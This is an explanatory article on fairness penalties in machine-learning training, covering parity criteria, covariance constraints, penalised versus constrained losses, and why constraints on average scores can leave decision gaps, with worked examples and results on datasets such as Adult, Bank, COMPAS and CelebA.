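# Fairness penalties in model training: covariance, correlation and maximum mean discrepancy

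## Scores, groups and the penalised training loss

A fairness penalty is a term that developers add to a machine-learning model's training objective so that the model gives similar outputs to different groups of people. The technique comes from algorithmic fairness, a field that studies how automated decisions about credit, jobs, bail or online speech affect groups defined by characteristics such as sex and race. Fairness penalties act during training, but developers can also adjust the data beforehand or the finished model's outputs.

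Deleting the column that records a person's sex or race does not solve the problem. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, attribute this to "redundant encodings", because other features often allow a model to predict the group anyway. A correction therefore has to act on the model's outputs, whatever its inputs.

Most models of this kind output a score s for each person or item. The score is a number, often between 0 and 1, that estimates how likely something is, such as a borrower defaulting or a comment being abusive. A decision threshold t turns the score into a decision D, where D = 1 (a positive decision) if s is above t and D = 0 otherwise. Training adjusts s, but the person concerned experiences only D. Y is the true label, which the model is trained to predict, and G is the group attribute, which many papers call the sensitive or protected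 attribute.

Developers often know G for only a few people. Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Putting Fairness Principles into Practice*, describe a Google classifier that predicted whether content broke a product policy and triggered action against content that scored too high. A small number of users had agreed to share their demographics, which the team could use in training and offline evaluation, but the live system had no group attribute for most users. Prost, Qian and colleagues (2019), also at Google, start from the same assumption in *Toward a better trade-off between performance and fairness with kernel-based distribution matching*. Developers in this position can't use group-specific thresholds, because these require each person's group at the moment of decision. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017), in *Fairness Constraints*, also point out that using the attribute to make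 a decision is itself a form of discrimination, known in law as disparate treatment. A training penalty needs the attribute only during training.

### Two criteria for equal treatment

Demographic parity requires the same rate of positive decisions in every group. For groups A and B:

P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B)

The vertical bar means "among", so the left side is the share of positive decisions among members of group A. The usual measure of failure is the difference between the two sides, though the 80% rule in US employment practice uses their ratio. The formula doesn't use true labels, so developers can enforce the criterion on large unlabelled datasets, which are cheaper to collect, as Cotter, Jiang and colleagues (2018) note in *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints*.

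The main objection to demographic parity is that it ignores the labels. If 30% of borrowers in group A and 10% in group B will default, a perfect predictor would flag exactly those shares and fail demographic parity by 20 percentage points. Hardt and colleagues make this objection and add that a lender could accept well-qualified applicants from one group and unqualified ones from the other and still pass, as long as the acceptance rates matched.

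Their alternative compares error rates among people with the same true label. In their version the positive outcome is the good one, such as repaying a loan, and the criterion asks that people who would repay have the same chance of getting the loan in each group:

P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

This equalises the true positive rate, and with it the false negative rate, since the two add up to 1. The Google papers use the same name, equality of opportunity, for a formula about the other kind of error:

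P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = B)

Here a positive decision is the harmful one, such as removing a comment or refusing a loan. A person is wronged when they receive that decision but their true label is negative, so the criterion equalises false positive rates. People who do not deserve the bad outcome should suffer it equally often in each group. If "positive" meant granting the loan, the same principle would equalise false negative rates. Hardt and colleagues use the term equalized odds for the stricter requirement that both error rates match across groups.

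Prost and colleagues measure failure by the false positive rate gap, the absolute difference between the two sides of the second formula. Beutel and colleagues report a ratio instead. The same result can look small as a gap and large as a ratio. If a filter wrongly removes 6 of every 100 acceptable comments from one group and 2 of every 100 from another, the gap is 4 percentage points and the ratio is 3.

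A perfect predictor always satisfies equality of opportunity because it makes no errors. But if Y records past decisions by biased loan officers, equal error rates measured against Y reproduce their bias. Zafar and colleagues consider demographic parity suitable when labels reflect past discrimination, but say it can mislead when the true outcome is known. The choice between the two criteria therefore depends largely on whether one trusts the labels, and a penalty cannot show whether they are reliable.

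### The penalised loss

Training a model means searching for parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) that make a loss small. The main loss measures prediction error. For yes-or-no labels it is usually cross-entropy, which grows as the model gives a lower probability to the label that turned out to be true. Fairness penalties add a second term:

total loss = main loss + λ × penalty

*Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the general form of the fairness objective, and the methods differ mainly in the second term, the penalty. The penalty is zero when the groups' scores match in whatever respect it measures, and it grows as they diverge. When the penalty weight λ is 0, the groups have no effect on training. A larger λ allows more prediction error in return for a smaller difference between the groups' scores.

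The simplest penalty is the mean score gap, the absolute difference between the two groups' average scores. Computing it over everyone encourages demographic parity, while computing it only over people with a particular true label encourages equality of opportunity. Both Google teams compute their penalties only over negative examples because they want to equalise the harm from false positives.

### Why the penalty acts on scores

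Gradient descent, the method used to train nearly all large models, cannot directly minimise the gap in decisions, even though that gap would be the natural choice for the second term. The algorithm works out how much the loss would change if each parameter moved by a tiny amount, then moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. But a tiny change in the parameters usually leaves the decision rate unchanged. If someone has a score of 0.45 and the threshold is 0.5, an update that raises the score to 0.46 changes neither the decision nor the group's rate. The rate changes only when someone's score crosses the threshold, and then it jumps. In a group of 200 people, each crossing changes the rate by half a percentage point.

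The gap in decisions is a step function of the parameters, so its slope is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps. Cotter and colleagues conclude that a gradient-based method "cannot be expected to succeed" on such a function. Zafar and colleagues had met the same difficulty with linear classifiers, where shifting the decision boundary does not affect the rule they wanted to enforce if everyone stays on the same side of it. The step function is also not convex, or bowl-shaped, so a search may settle at a low point that is not the lowest.

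The problem remains in newer methods. *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (2026) describes a way to build fairness guarantees into a neural network's architecture, where the yes-or-no step in demographic parity also breaks both convexity and differentiability. In *Online augmented plug-in inference for multi-group fair prediction*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) study models that learn from a continuous stream of data. They penalise differences in average scores for the same reason and check the decisions separately afterwards.

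Scores change smoothly with the parameters, so researchers use them to build substitutes for the true fairness criterion. One substitute uses the raw score, and another uses a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises gradually instead of jumping at the threshold. *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness*, a 2023 paper, calls the difference between the true criterion and its substitute the surrogate-fairness gap. Only the step function guarantees a gap of zero. The gap tends to be larger for unbounded substitutes such as the raw score, where one extreme value can have a large effect, than for bounded ones such as the sigmoid.

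There is still a good theoretical reason to work on scores. Hardt and colleagues show that if the score is statistically independent of the group among people with the same true label, every threshold gives equal error rates. Fully equal score distributions are therefore more than enough. Common penalties require less than that, or estimate it from small samples, and Shi and colleagues warn that lowering a penalty on average scores may not reduce the gap in decisions at all.

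### Constraints, penalties and Lagrange multipliers

Some of the literature sets a limit where the rest adds a penalty. The developer asks for the lowest main loss among all models whose gap g is no larger than some number c. The two formulations are close relatives, and the link is the Lagrange multiplier, a device from calculus that folds a limit into the objective:

main loss + λ × (g − c)

Since c is fixed, subtracting λ × c does not affect which model minimises the total, and dropping that term leaves the penalised loss. A one-variable example shows how a limit corresponds to a weight. Minimising (x − 3)² subject to x being at most 1 gives x = 1, the closest allowed value to 3. Minimising (x − 3)² + 4x without the limit also gives x = 1, so a weight of 4 has the same effect as the limit.

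Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) state in *Position* that if the main loss and the constraint are both convex, and a multiplier exists at the constrained solution, then that solution also minimises the penalised loss with the multiplier as its weight. Logistic regression with a limit on the covariance between group and score meets the convexity condition, and Zafar and colleagues remark that their constrained problem can be rewritten in penalised form, with the multipliers as the weights. In that setting, the choice between a constraint and a penalty is partly one of convenience, though the developer still has to find the right λ, which cannot be read directly from c.

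Neural network training is not convex, so the correspondence can break. Ramirez and colleagues give an example small enough to check by hand. The problem is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x being at most 0.6. (They leave the limit general; 0.6 makes the arithmetic easy.) The cosine falls as x grows, so the best permitted point is where sin x reaches 0.6, at x ≈ 0.64, with a loss of 0.8. The penalised version minimises cos x + λ sin x. For any λ below 1 the minimum is at x = π/2, where sin x is 1, far above the limit. For any λ above 1 it is at x = 0, where sin x is 0 and the loss is 1, higher than necessary, so no weight gives x ≈ 0.64. The Lagrange multiplier at that point is 0.75, but with λ = 0.75 the penalised loss there is 1.25, its highest value on the interval.

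They built the example to fail, and a real network's trade-off between accuracy and fairness may be better behaved, but nobody can tell in advance, since checking the curve around the chosen limit amounts to solving the constrained problem. In a classification experiment, they required the average predicted probability of one class to be at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty weights spread over six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average between about 50% and 54%, the six largest pushed it to 75% or more, and none produced an average of 70%. They then let the multiplier adjust itself during training, so that it rose while the average was below 70% and fell once the average was above it. This reached the target for 15 of 20 step sizes, with 84% accuracy, compared with 74% for the fixed weight that came closest to the target. They concede that a finer search would probably have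 found a workable weight, so the result shows that fixed weights are hard to tune but leaves open whether they can reach the target.

Cotter and colleagues show that training with adjustable multipliers may never settle when the model is non-convex, and may swing between solutions instead. They propose keeping a set of models and picking one at random for each decision; with m constraints, m + 1 models are enough. They also partly solve the problem that decision counts change in jumps and so give no useful gradient. Only the step that updates the model needs a gradient, so that step can use a smooth substitute for the counts, while the step that updates the multiplier uses the actual counts.

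Ramirez and colleagues would reserve constraints for non-negotiable requirements and accept penalties for soft preferences and for proxies without a clear cut-off. By that test, a penalty is reasonable for a quantity computed on scores. A firm limit on the mean score gap would constrain the wrong quantity, because laws and policies concern decisions. Ramirez and colleagues' concern about accountability still applies, though. A developer who lowers λ to recover some accuracy has relaxed the fairness requirement, and this can look like routine tuning unless someone also reports the gap in decisions.

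### An example with eight people

Consider two groups of four people and a decision threshold of 0.5.

| | Scores | Scores above 0.5 | Positive decision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 2 of 4 | 50% |
| Group B | 0.45, 0.45, 0.45, 0.65 | 1 of 4 | 25% |

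## The covariance constraint

Group B's positive decision rate in this example is half of group A's. That would fail the 80% rule, a benchmark for hiring procedures that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal agencies set out in *Adoption by Four Agencies of Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978). Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), a group's selection rate points to adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) discussed how the law on adverse impact may apply to hiring tools that use AI.

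Zafar and colleagues turned the rule into a target for machine learning. Their p% rule requires the lower of two groups' positive decision rates to be at least p% of the higher one. A 100% rule requires equal rates, and the legal benchmark is p = 80. Whoever runs the system chooses p, and might choose 50.

### Mutual information, an earlier penalty

Like the gap in decisions, this ratio needs a smooth substitute in training. Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues (2012), in *Fairness-Aware Classifier with Prejudice Remover Regularizer*, had proposed one before Zafar and colleagues. They added a penalty on the mutual information between the decision and the group attribute:

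mutual information = Σ P(d, g) × ln [ P(d, g) / (P(d) × P(g)) ]

The sum runs over every combination of decision d and group g. It is zero when decision and group are statistically independent, and it grows as one becomes easier to predict from the other. To make the penalty smooth, they estimated each group's decision rate by averaging the model's predicted probabilities over the group's members. The penalty is then zero exactly when the groups' average probabilities match, so it closely resembles a penalty on the mean score gap.

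They tested it on 16,281 records from Adult, a US census dataset in which the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Logistic regression without the sex column was 85.0% accurate, and the share of men it predicted to be high earners was 18.4 percentage points above the share of women. A penalty weight of 15 cut the gap to 5.0 points and accuracy to 80.1%. A weight of 30 cut the gap to 1.0 point and accuracy to 76.9%, only slightly above the roughly 75% that a model could reach by predicting low income for everyone. An older method by Calders and Verwer, which adjusts a simple probabilistic classifier until the gap closes, reached 81.3% accuracy with almost no gap.

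The penalty had two further drawbacks. Kamishima and colleagues fitted separate parameters for each group, so the model needed a person's group as an input when it made a decision. The penalised loss was also not convex, and they acknowledge that training sometimes stopped at a local minimum. *BiMi Sheets* (Defrance, Bied and colleagues, 2025) still lists the method among those in the AIF360 fairness toolkit, and *MIFair* (Monnier, George and colleagues) draws on it for a method that handles combinations of attributes and more than two possible outcomes.

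### From covariance to the mean score gap

Zafar and colleagues posted the first version of their method in 2015 and published it in 2017. It uses the group attribute only in training, and with linear models it keeps the training problem convex. They work with classifiers that draw a boundary through the space of input features x. The score is s = θ·x, the sum of a person's features, each multiplied by a parameter in θ. The boundary is where s = 0, and the decision is positive on one side and negative on the other. Zafar and colleagues call s the signed distance to the boundary, although strictly it is that distance multiplied by the length of θ. Logistic regression converts s into a probability with a sigmoid, which maps 0 to 0.5.

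Their measure of unfairness is the covariance between the group attribute and the score. For N people:

covariance = (1/N) × Σ (Gᵢ − Ḡ) × sᵢ

Here Ḡ is the average of G. The textbook definition also subtracts the average score from each sᵢ, but this makes no difference because the deviations Gᵢ − Ḡ add up to zero. G can be a continuous quantity such as age, to which the p% rule does not apply.

When G is 0 or 1, the covariance is the mean score gap in another unit. Let p be the share of people with G = 1 (no relation to the p in the p% rule). Then Ḡ = p, so each person in group 1 contributes (1 − p)s to the sum and each person in group 0 contributes −ps. Group 1 has pN members with an average score m₁, and together they contribute p(1 − p)N × m₁. Group 0 has (1 − p)N members with an average score m₀, and they contribute −p(1 − p)N × m₀. Adding the two and dividing by N gives:

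covariance = p(1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀)

Limiting the covariance therefore limits the gap between the groups' mean scores. In the example of eight people, the covariance is zero because both groups average 0.5, but the selection rates still fail the 80% rule.

A covariance limit of c allows a mean score gap of c/(p(1 − p)). The factor p(1 − p) is largest, at 0.25, when the groups are equal in size, and it shrinks as one of them gets smaller, so a fixed c is loosest for the smallest groups. Women make up 32.5% of the Adult dataset, which gives a factor of 0.219 and an allowed gap of 4.6c. In the second dataset that Zafar and colleagues used, 95.2% of people belong to one group, so the factor is 0.046 and the allowed gap is 21.9c. For the 353 people in Adult whose recorded race is "Other", compared with everyone else, the allowed gap is 129c. Zafar and colleagues avoid this dependence on group size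 by setting c as a fraction of the unconstrained model's covariance, which makes the factor cancel out.

### Why the problem stays convex

Substituting s = θ·x into the covariance formula gives:

covariance = θ·v, where v = (1/N) × Σ (Gᵢ − Ḡ) × xᵢ

The vector v does not depend on θ, so the covariance is linear in θ. For two groups, v is p(1 − p) times the difference between their average features, and a developer can compute it once, before training. Requiring the covariance to lie between −c and c imposes two linear inequalities, which restrict θ to the region between two parallel planes. That region is convex, so if the main loss is also convex, a standard solver finds the best permitted model. Zafar and colleagues justify this step by calling the covariance convex, but convexity alone would justify only the upper limit, and the lower limit works because the covariance is linear.

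With a limit of zero, the model can use features whose averages differ between groups as long as their effects on the mean score gap cancel out. Suppose group 1 averages 2 units more than group 0 on one feature and 1 unit less on another. Zero covariance then requires 2θ₁ − θ₂ = 0, or θ₂ = 2θ₁.

The argument also applies to support vector machines (SVMs), another family of classifiers that separate two classes with a boundary, including versions with curved boundaries. Their scores are weighted sums of similarities to the training examples, so the covariance is linear in those weights. A neural network's score is not linear in its parameters, so the guarantee does not hold.

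For an attribute with several values, such as race, the developer creates one yes-or-no attribute per value and constrains each separately. A model can treat each sex and each race equally on average and still disadvantage a combination of the two, such as Black women, so Zafar and colleagues recommend in their 2019 journal version that developers who care about several attributes also constrain the combinations.

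### A limit on unfairness or a limit on loss

The first formulation looks for the most accurate model within a covariance limit:

minimise the main loss L(θ), subject to −c ≤ covariance ≤ c

The second reverses the roles. It looks for the smallest covariance that the developer can get without raising the loss too far:

minimise |covariance|, subject to L(θ) ≤ (1 + γ) × L(θ*)

Here θ* is the model trained without constraints, and γ is the extra loss that the developer will accept, so γ = 0.1 allows 10% more. Zafar and colleagues had in mind the "business necessity" clause of US disparate-impact law, under which an employer with a legitimate performance requirement should meet it in the way that causes the least disparate impact. They suggest γ = 0 to get as much fairness as possible without increasing the loss. But logistic regression normally has a single θ that minimizes the loss, so only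 the original model meets that condition.

A variant of the second formulation limits the extra loss for each person separately:

Lᵢ(θ) ≤ (1 + γᵢ) × Lᵢ(θ*)

Suppose a person's true label is positive and the original model gave them a probability of 0.8, so their cross-entropy loss is −ln 0.8. With γᵢ = 0, the new model must give them at least 0.8. With γᵢ = 1, their loss may double, so their probability may fall to 0.8², or 0.64, which still puts them in the positive class. Zafar and colleagues describe γᵢ = 0 as a guarantee that the person's chance of a positive decision will not fall. That is right for people with positive labels, but for people with negative labels it stops the chance from rising.

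### Results on synthetic data, Adult and Bank

Zafar and colleagues first tested the constraint on two artificial datasets of 4,000 people each, with half the labels positive. The datasets differed only in how strongly the group attribute correlated with the label. Unconstrained logistic regression was 87% accurate on both. On the dataset with the weaker correlation, it gave positive decisions to 33% of one group and 74% of the other. A tight covariance limit brought these rates to 50% and 51% but lowered accuracy to 74%. On the dataset with the stronger correlation, the constraint brought the rates from 21% and 87% to 47% and 46% but lowered accuracy to 60%, where random guessing would get 50%.

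The real datasets, Adult and Bank, were milder. Adult has 45,222 people with 14 features each, and its groups were women and men. Bank has 41,188 clients of a bank with 20 features each, and the task is to predict who will take out a term deposit, a fixed-term savings product. Zafar and colleagues treated clients aged 25 to 60 as the protected group, and everyone younger or older formed the other group. They split each dataset at random five times into 70% for training and 30% for testing, and averaged the results.

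| Unconstrained logistic regression | Accuracy | Positive rate, protected group | Positive rate, other group | Lower rate as a share of higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 84.6% | 8% | 26% | 31% |
| Bank | 91.1% | 6% | 25% | 24% |

Both models fall far short of the 80% rule. Their ratios are also lower than those in the training labels, where the lower rate is 36% of the higher one in Adult and 30% in Bank.

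As the covariance limit tightened, the groups' decision rates converged and the training loss rose. The relationship between covariance and the gap in decision rates was almost the same on test data as on training data. Zafar and colleagues compared their models with preferential sampling, which resamples the training data before fitting an ordinary classifier, and with Kamishima and colleagues' penalty. Preferential sampling did worst and never satisfied the 80% rule. Kamishima and colleagues' penalty performed about as well as the covariance constraint, slightly worse on Adult and slightly better on Bank. However, it used the group attribute when making decisions.

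The 2019 version added separate decision thresholds for each group, which had the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness but relied on the group attribute. When Zafar and colleagues gave their model the group attribute too, the difference nearly disappeared. On Adult, the constrained model was 83.9% accurate with a gap of 9 points between the groups' positive rates, while separate thresholds tuned to a similar gap were 84.0% accurate with a gap of 7 points. On Bank, the constrained model was 90.8% accurate with a 1-point gap, and separate thresholds were 90.9% accurate with no gap.

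Only 11% of the clients in Bank took out a deposit, so a model that predicted "no" for everyone would be 88.7% accurate. The unconstrained model is only 2.4 points more accurate than that, so a loss of a few tenths of a point matters more than it sounds. Defrance and colleagues cite research that found Adult unsuitable for benchmarking methods of this kind.

Race was a harder test because the Adult dataset has five racial groups. The constraint made positive rates nearly equal for four of them, at what Zafar and colleagues call a modest loss of accuracy. The exception was "Other", which was too small for a reliable estimate of the covariance.

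### Who moved into and out of the positive class

Two models can have the same ratio of decision rates but affect people very differently. On the Adult dataset, the constrained models moved some men from the positive class to the negative class and some women the other way. On the Bank dataset, they closed the gap only by taking positive decisions away from clients under 25 or over 60, and no client aged 25 to 60 gained a positive decision.

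Group sizes explain the result on Bank. Raising the rate of the 39,210 clients aged 25 to 60 from 6% to 25% would have added about 7,400 positive predictions, most of them wrong, since only 10% of those clients took out a deposit. Lowering the rate of the other 1,978 clients to 6% changes fewer than 400 predictions. The covariance depends only on the difference between the groups' averages, so the constraint doesn't favor either change, and the main loss determines which one happens. In the 2015 version, tighter limits on Adult also always put more people in the negative class. Zafar and colleagues countered this by doubling the penalty for misclassifying people with high incomes.

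They motivated the second formulation with the example of a bank that wants new subscribers and would not welcome a method that discards likely ones. When they limited the overall loss, the model still moved some people in the better-off group out of the positive class. When they instead required everyone in that group whom the original model had classed as positive to remain positive, the model closed the gap by adding people from both groups to the positive class. This protected the chosen individuals but reduced accuracy more at the same ratio of decision rates.

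### What the guarantee covers

Because the first formulation is convex, every model it produces is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other θ has both a lower training loss and a lower covariance. But developers usually want to trade off accuracy and the p% rule, and a model that is Pareto optimal for loss and covariance may not be Pareto optimal for those two measures.

No formula connects a value of the covariance to a value of p. Zafar and colleagues write that the relation is "only empirically observed" and that it depends on the classifier and the data. A developer who needs to satisfy the 80% rule therefore has to try different limits on the covariance and measure the decision rates each time.

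They do claim that equal decision rates bring the covariance close to zero when the dataset is large enough, but this is not true in general. If half of group 1 scores −1 and half scores 1, while half of group 0 scores −1 and half scores 3, both groups have a positive rate of 50%, but the average score is 0 in group 1 and 1 in group 0. A covariance limit of zero would rule out this model even though it satisfies demographic parity, and training might then produce a less accurate one.

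### The extension to error rates

Neither demographic parity nor the constraint as described so far uses true labels. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017) adapted the constraint to error rates in *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact*, where they call unequal error rates between groups disparate mistreatment.

They keep the covariance but replace the score. Write the true label as y = 1 or y = −1, so that y × s is negative exactly when the classifier is wrong. Then define:

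g = min(0, y × s)

The value of g is zero for a correct decision, and for an error it is minus the score's distance from the boundary. To equalise false positive rates, the developer limits the covariance between G and g, counting only the errors on people whose true label is negative.

This covariance is also a difference of averages. Among a group's true negatives, the average of g is minus the false positive rate times the false positives' average distance from the boundary. If one group has a false positive rate of 10% and an average distance of 2, and the other has a rate of 20% and an average distance of 1, the products match and the covariance is zero despite the unequal rates. The 2017 formula also averaged g over everyone in the dataset, so each group's average depended on its share of true negatives, and the constraint could leave false positive rates unequal whenever those shares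 differed. Zafar and colleagues corrected this in 2019 by averaging over true negatives only.

The function g has a kink where the decision changes from right to wrong, so this covariance is not linear in θ. But it is a difference of two convex functions, so a solver can use convex-concave programming. The solver replaces the part that makes the problem nonconvex with a linear approximation around the current solution, solves the resulting convex problem, and repeats. This usually works well, but it may stop short of the best solution, and the Pareto guarantee no longer holds.

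Experiments on artificial data showed that the effect of a constraint depends on the pattern of errors. In one dataset, the group with more false positives had fewer false negatives. Constraining either error rate closed both gaps and lowered accuracy from 78% to 75%. In another, one group was harder to classify and had more errors of both kinds. Constraining only false negatives widened the false positive gap from 25 points to 55. Constraining both rates closed both gaps and lowered accuracy from 80% to 69%. In the 2019 version of this experiment, the model equalised the error rates by putting almost everyone in the positive class, with false positive rates of 80% and 85% for the two groups and an accuracy of 58%.

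The main real dataset was COMPAS, which the news organisation ProPublica compiled from records of defendants in Broward County, Florida. The experiments used data on 5,278 Black and white defendants to predict who would reoffend within two years. Every method in the table had access to race when making decisions. Each gap is the Black rate minus the white rate, in percentage points.

| COMPAS | Accuracy | False positive gap | False negative gap |
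|---|---|---|---|
| 2017, no constraint | 66.8% | 18 | −30 |
| 2017, covariance constraint on both rates | 66.1% | 3 | −11 |
| 2017, separate thresholds | 64.5% | −1 | −1 |
| 2019, no constraint | 66.4% | 18 | −29 |
| 2019, covariance constraint on both rates | 65.4% | −2 | −3 |
| 2019, separate thresholds | 63.2% | 2 | 1 |

In 2017 the constraint reduced accuracy only slightly but left a false negative gap of 11 points, which Zafar and colleagues attribute to having only 2,639 training examples. It did much better in 2019, after they corrected the formula, but they also trained on 70% of the data instead of 50%, so the correction may not account for the whole improvement. In both years, separate thresholds narrowed the gaps slightly more but lowered accuracy by about 2 more points.

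The 2019 paper also tested the constraint without race as an input, on 5,832 records of New York police stops, half of which turned up a weapon. The unconstrained model was 75.1% accurate, with gaps of 27 and 12 points in the two error rates. With race as an input, constraining both rates reduced each gap to 7 points and accuracy to 72.6%. Without race, the gaps fell to 5 and 4 points, but accuracy fell to 64.2%.

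## When equal average scores still give unequal decisions

In the example of eight people, the covariance is zero even though group A gets positive decisions at twice group B's rate. The size and direction of that gap depend on the threshold, while the groups' mean scores stay equal. At the original threshold, two of the four people in group A pass and one of the four in group B does, which gives A a 25-point advantage. At 0.42, the same two people in A pass but so does everyone in B, which gives B a 50-point advantage. At 0.7, one person in A passes and nobody in B does.

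The example is invented, but Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020), in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, found the same failure in popular methods on real data and designed a training procedure to avoid it. They call substitutes for the step function relaxations, and the one that uses the raw score the linear relaxation. Zafar and colleagues use the linear relaxation in their covariance constraint. Donini, Oneto and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical Risk Minimization under Fairness Constraints*, use it to constrain the mean score gap directly, among people with positive labels.

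### Why the intercept has no effect

Both constraints are weighted sums of the scores:

constraint value = (1/N) × Σ C(Gᵢ) × sᵢ

For the mean score gap, the weight C is N/N₁ for each of the N₁ people in group 1 and −N/N₀ for each of the N₀ people in group 0. Now split the score into a part h that depends on a person's features and a constant b, the intercept, so that s = h + b. The constraint value becomes:

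(1/N) × Σ C(Gᵢ) × hᵢ + b × (1/N) × Σ C(Gᵢ)

The weights add up to N₁ × N/N₁ − N₀ × N/N₀ = N − N = 0, so the term with b vanishes. The covariance weights differ only by a constant factor, so they also add up to zero.

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.42 is equivalent to adding 0.08 to the intercept. That change reversed the decision gap in the eight-person example but cannot affect the constraint. The main loss alone therefore determines the intercept, and training moves it towards the value that best predicts the labels, however large the resulting gap in decisions.

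Lohaus and colleagues illustrated this on 600 artificial data points. They plotted the true gap and its linear relaxation for straight-line classifiers with many combinations of slope and intercept. The true gap varied with both slope and intercept, while the relaxation varied only with the slope.

Donini and colleagues give a condition under which the linear relaxation is safe. If scores are close on average to the decisions they produce, coded as −1 and 1, the decision gap can exceed the relaxed gap by only a small amount. Lohaus and colleagues object that the condition is not convex, so it is hard to enforce during training, and that Donini and colleagues check it only after training. At that point, a developer can measure the decision gap directly by counting decisions, without relying on the condition.

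### How a flexible model meets the constraint

A model can also close the mean score gap by changing the scores of a few people. Suppose the threshold is 0 and each group has 100 people. In group A, 50 people score 1 and 50 score −1. In group B, 20 score 1 and 80 score −1. The decision gap is 30 percentage points and the mean score gap is 0.6. If the model raises six people in group B from 1 to 11, the group's mean rises from −0.6 to 0, the same as group A's. All six were already above the threshold, so no decision changes.

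This need not reduce accuracy. Lohaus and colleagues trained with the hinge loss, which is zero once a person's score is on the correct side of the threshold by at least 1. If the six people have positive labels, their loss is zero whether they score 1 or 11. The only limits are regularisation, a term that discourages large parameters, and the model's inability to change six people's scores without changing everyone else's. A flexible model can change a few people's scores separately much more easily than a simple linear model can.

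Lohaus and colleagues tested this on 1,000 training points from the Adult dataset with a kernel classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of a person's similarities to a set of reference examples. Their radial basis function (RBF) kernel makes similarity fall with distance and allows curved boundaries. Under weak regularisation, which allows complex models, tightening the fairness limit had no effect on the decision gap in the test data. It reduced the gap only under stronger regularisation. The training problem was convex, so the cause was the constraint itself, not a solver stuck at a poor solution.

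Extreme scores also occur in simple models. *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness* found that with logistic regression, 7.61% of test points in Adult, 5.12% in COMPAS and 0.82% in Bank lay unusually far from the decision boundary. Almost all of them were on the positive side, where they can shift a group's average score without changing its decision rate.

The clearest evidence comes from CelebA, a dataset of 202,599 photographs of celebrities. Lohaus and colleagues predicted whether a person was smiling from 38 recorded attributes, such as black hair or eyeglasses, with sex as the group attribute. They set every fairness limit to zero and averaged ten runs. These are the results for demographic parity with linear classifiers:

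| CelebA | Decision gap (points) | Mean score gap | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 25 | 0.51 | 16% |
| Zafar and colleagues | 21 | 0.02 | 16% |
| Donini and colleagues | 22 | 0.02 | 15% |
| Cotter and colleagues | 5 | 0.43 | 18% |
| SearchFair | 2 | 0.42 | 19% |

The linear relaxations removed nearly all of the mean score gap but only 3 or 4 points of the decision gap. SearchFair, proposed by Lohaus and colleagues, and the method by Cotter and colleagues, which adjusts its multiplier using actual decisions, nearly eliminated the decision gap but left most of the mean score gap.

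Zafar and colleagues claimed "fine-grained control on the degree of fairness", and their logistic regression results support this on Adult and Bank. Lohaus and colleagues also got reasonably small gaps from the linear relaxations on Adult with a linear kernel, and on a Dutch census dataset, but the gaps grew when they switched to the RBF kernel. On CelebA, the RBF kernel gave somewhat smaller gaps than the linear one, but a 17-point gap remained. A constraint on average scores can work well on one dataset and fail on another, and a developer can find out which only by counting decisions.

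### Relaxations that bend or bracket the step function

Lohaus and colleagues also adapted Zafar and colleagues' error-rate constraint to demographic parity. The adapted constraint replaces each decision with min(0, s), which equals the score s below the threshold and zero above it. This follows the true gap more closely than the linear relaxation does, but still not closely, and the optimization problem remains convex-concave.

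The example of eight people shows that this substitute can even have the wrong sign. Measured from the threshold of 0.5, group A's scores are −0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, so the average of min(0, s) is −0.1. Group B's scores are −0.05, −0.05, −0.05 and 0.15, so the same average is −0.0375. Group B is ahead by this measure, although group A has twice its positive decision rate. A penalty on the difference would therefore push the model to help group A, which already gets more positive decisions.

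Wu, Zhang and Wu (2019), in *On Convexity and Bounds of Fairness-Aware Classification*, instead bound the gap from above and below. They rewrite it as the positive rate of group 1 plus the negative rate of group 0, minus 1, where each rate is an average of step functions of the score s. Replacing the steps with max(0, 1 + s) in the positive rate and max(0, 1 − s) in the negative rate gives a convex function that is never below the true gap. Replacing them with min(1, s) and min(1, −s) gives a concave function that is never above it. Setting a maximum for the upper function and a minimum for the lower one keeps the problem convex, and Wu and colleagues prove which maximums and minimums guarantee a given limit on the true gap.

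But the bracket is very wide. If all scores lie between −1 and 1, the upper function equals the mean score gap plus 1, and the lower one equals the mean score gap minus 1. For the eight people, the bracket runs from −100 to 100 points, which covers every possible gap. Lohaus and colleagues found that on their artificial data, no classifier could satisfy the constraints if the guaranteed limits in both directions were 1.13 or less. A gap in rates can never exceed 1, so any guarantee that a classifier could meet on that data allowed every possible gap.

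### SearchFair

Lohaus and colleagues kept a convex substitute but stopped relying on its value. SearchFair minimises:

main loss + λ × R + regularisation

Here R approximates the signed gap, without an absolute value. A growing λ therefore moves the advantage steadily from one group towards the other and can overshoot. The procedure looks for the point in between:

1. Train with λ = 0 and measure the actual decision gap. If group 1 is ahead, use Wu and colleagues' upper function as R. If group 0 is ahead, use the negative of the lower function.
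2. Train with λ = 1 and check that the gap has changed sign. If it has not, choose another λ or another R.
3. Train with λ halfway between the two values and measure the gap again. Replace whichever endpoint has a gap of the same sign.
4. Repeat step 3, ten times in their experiments, and keep the endpoint with the smaller gap.

Ten halvings narrow the range for λ from a width of 1 to about 0.001 and require training 12 models. For scores between −1 and 1, R differs from the mean score gap only by a constant and possibly a sign, so the method's advantage comes from choosing λ based on the model's decisions.

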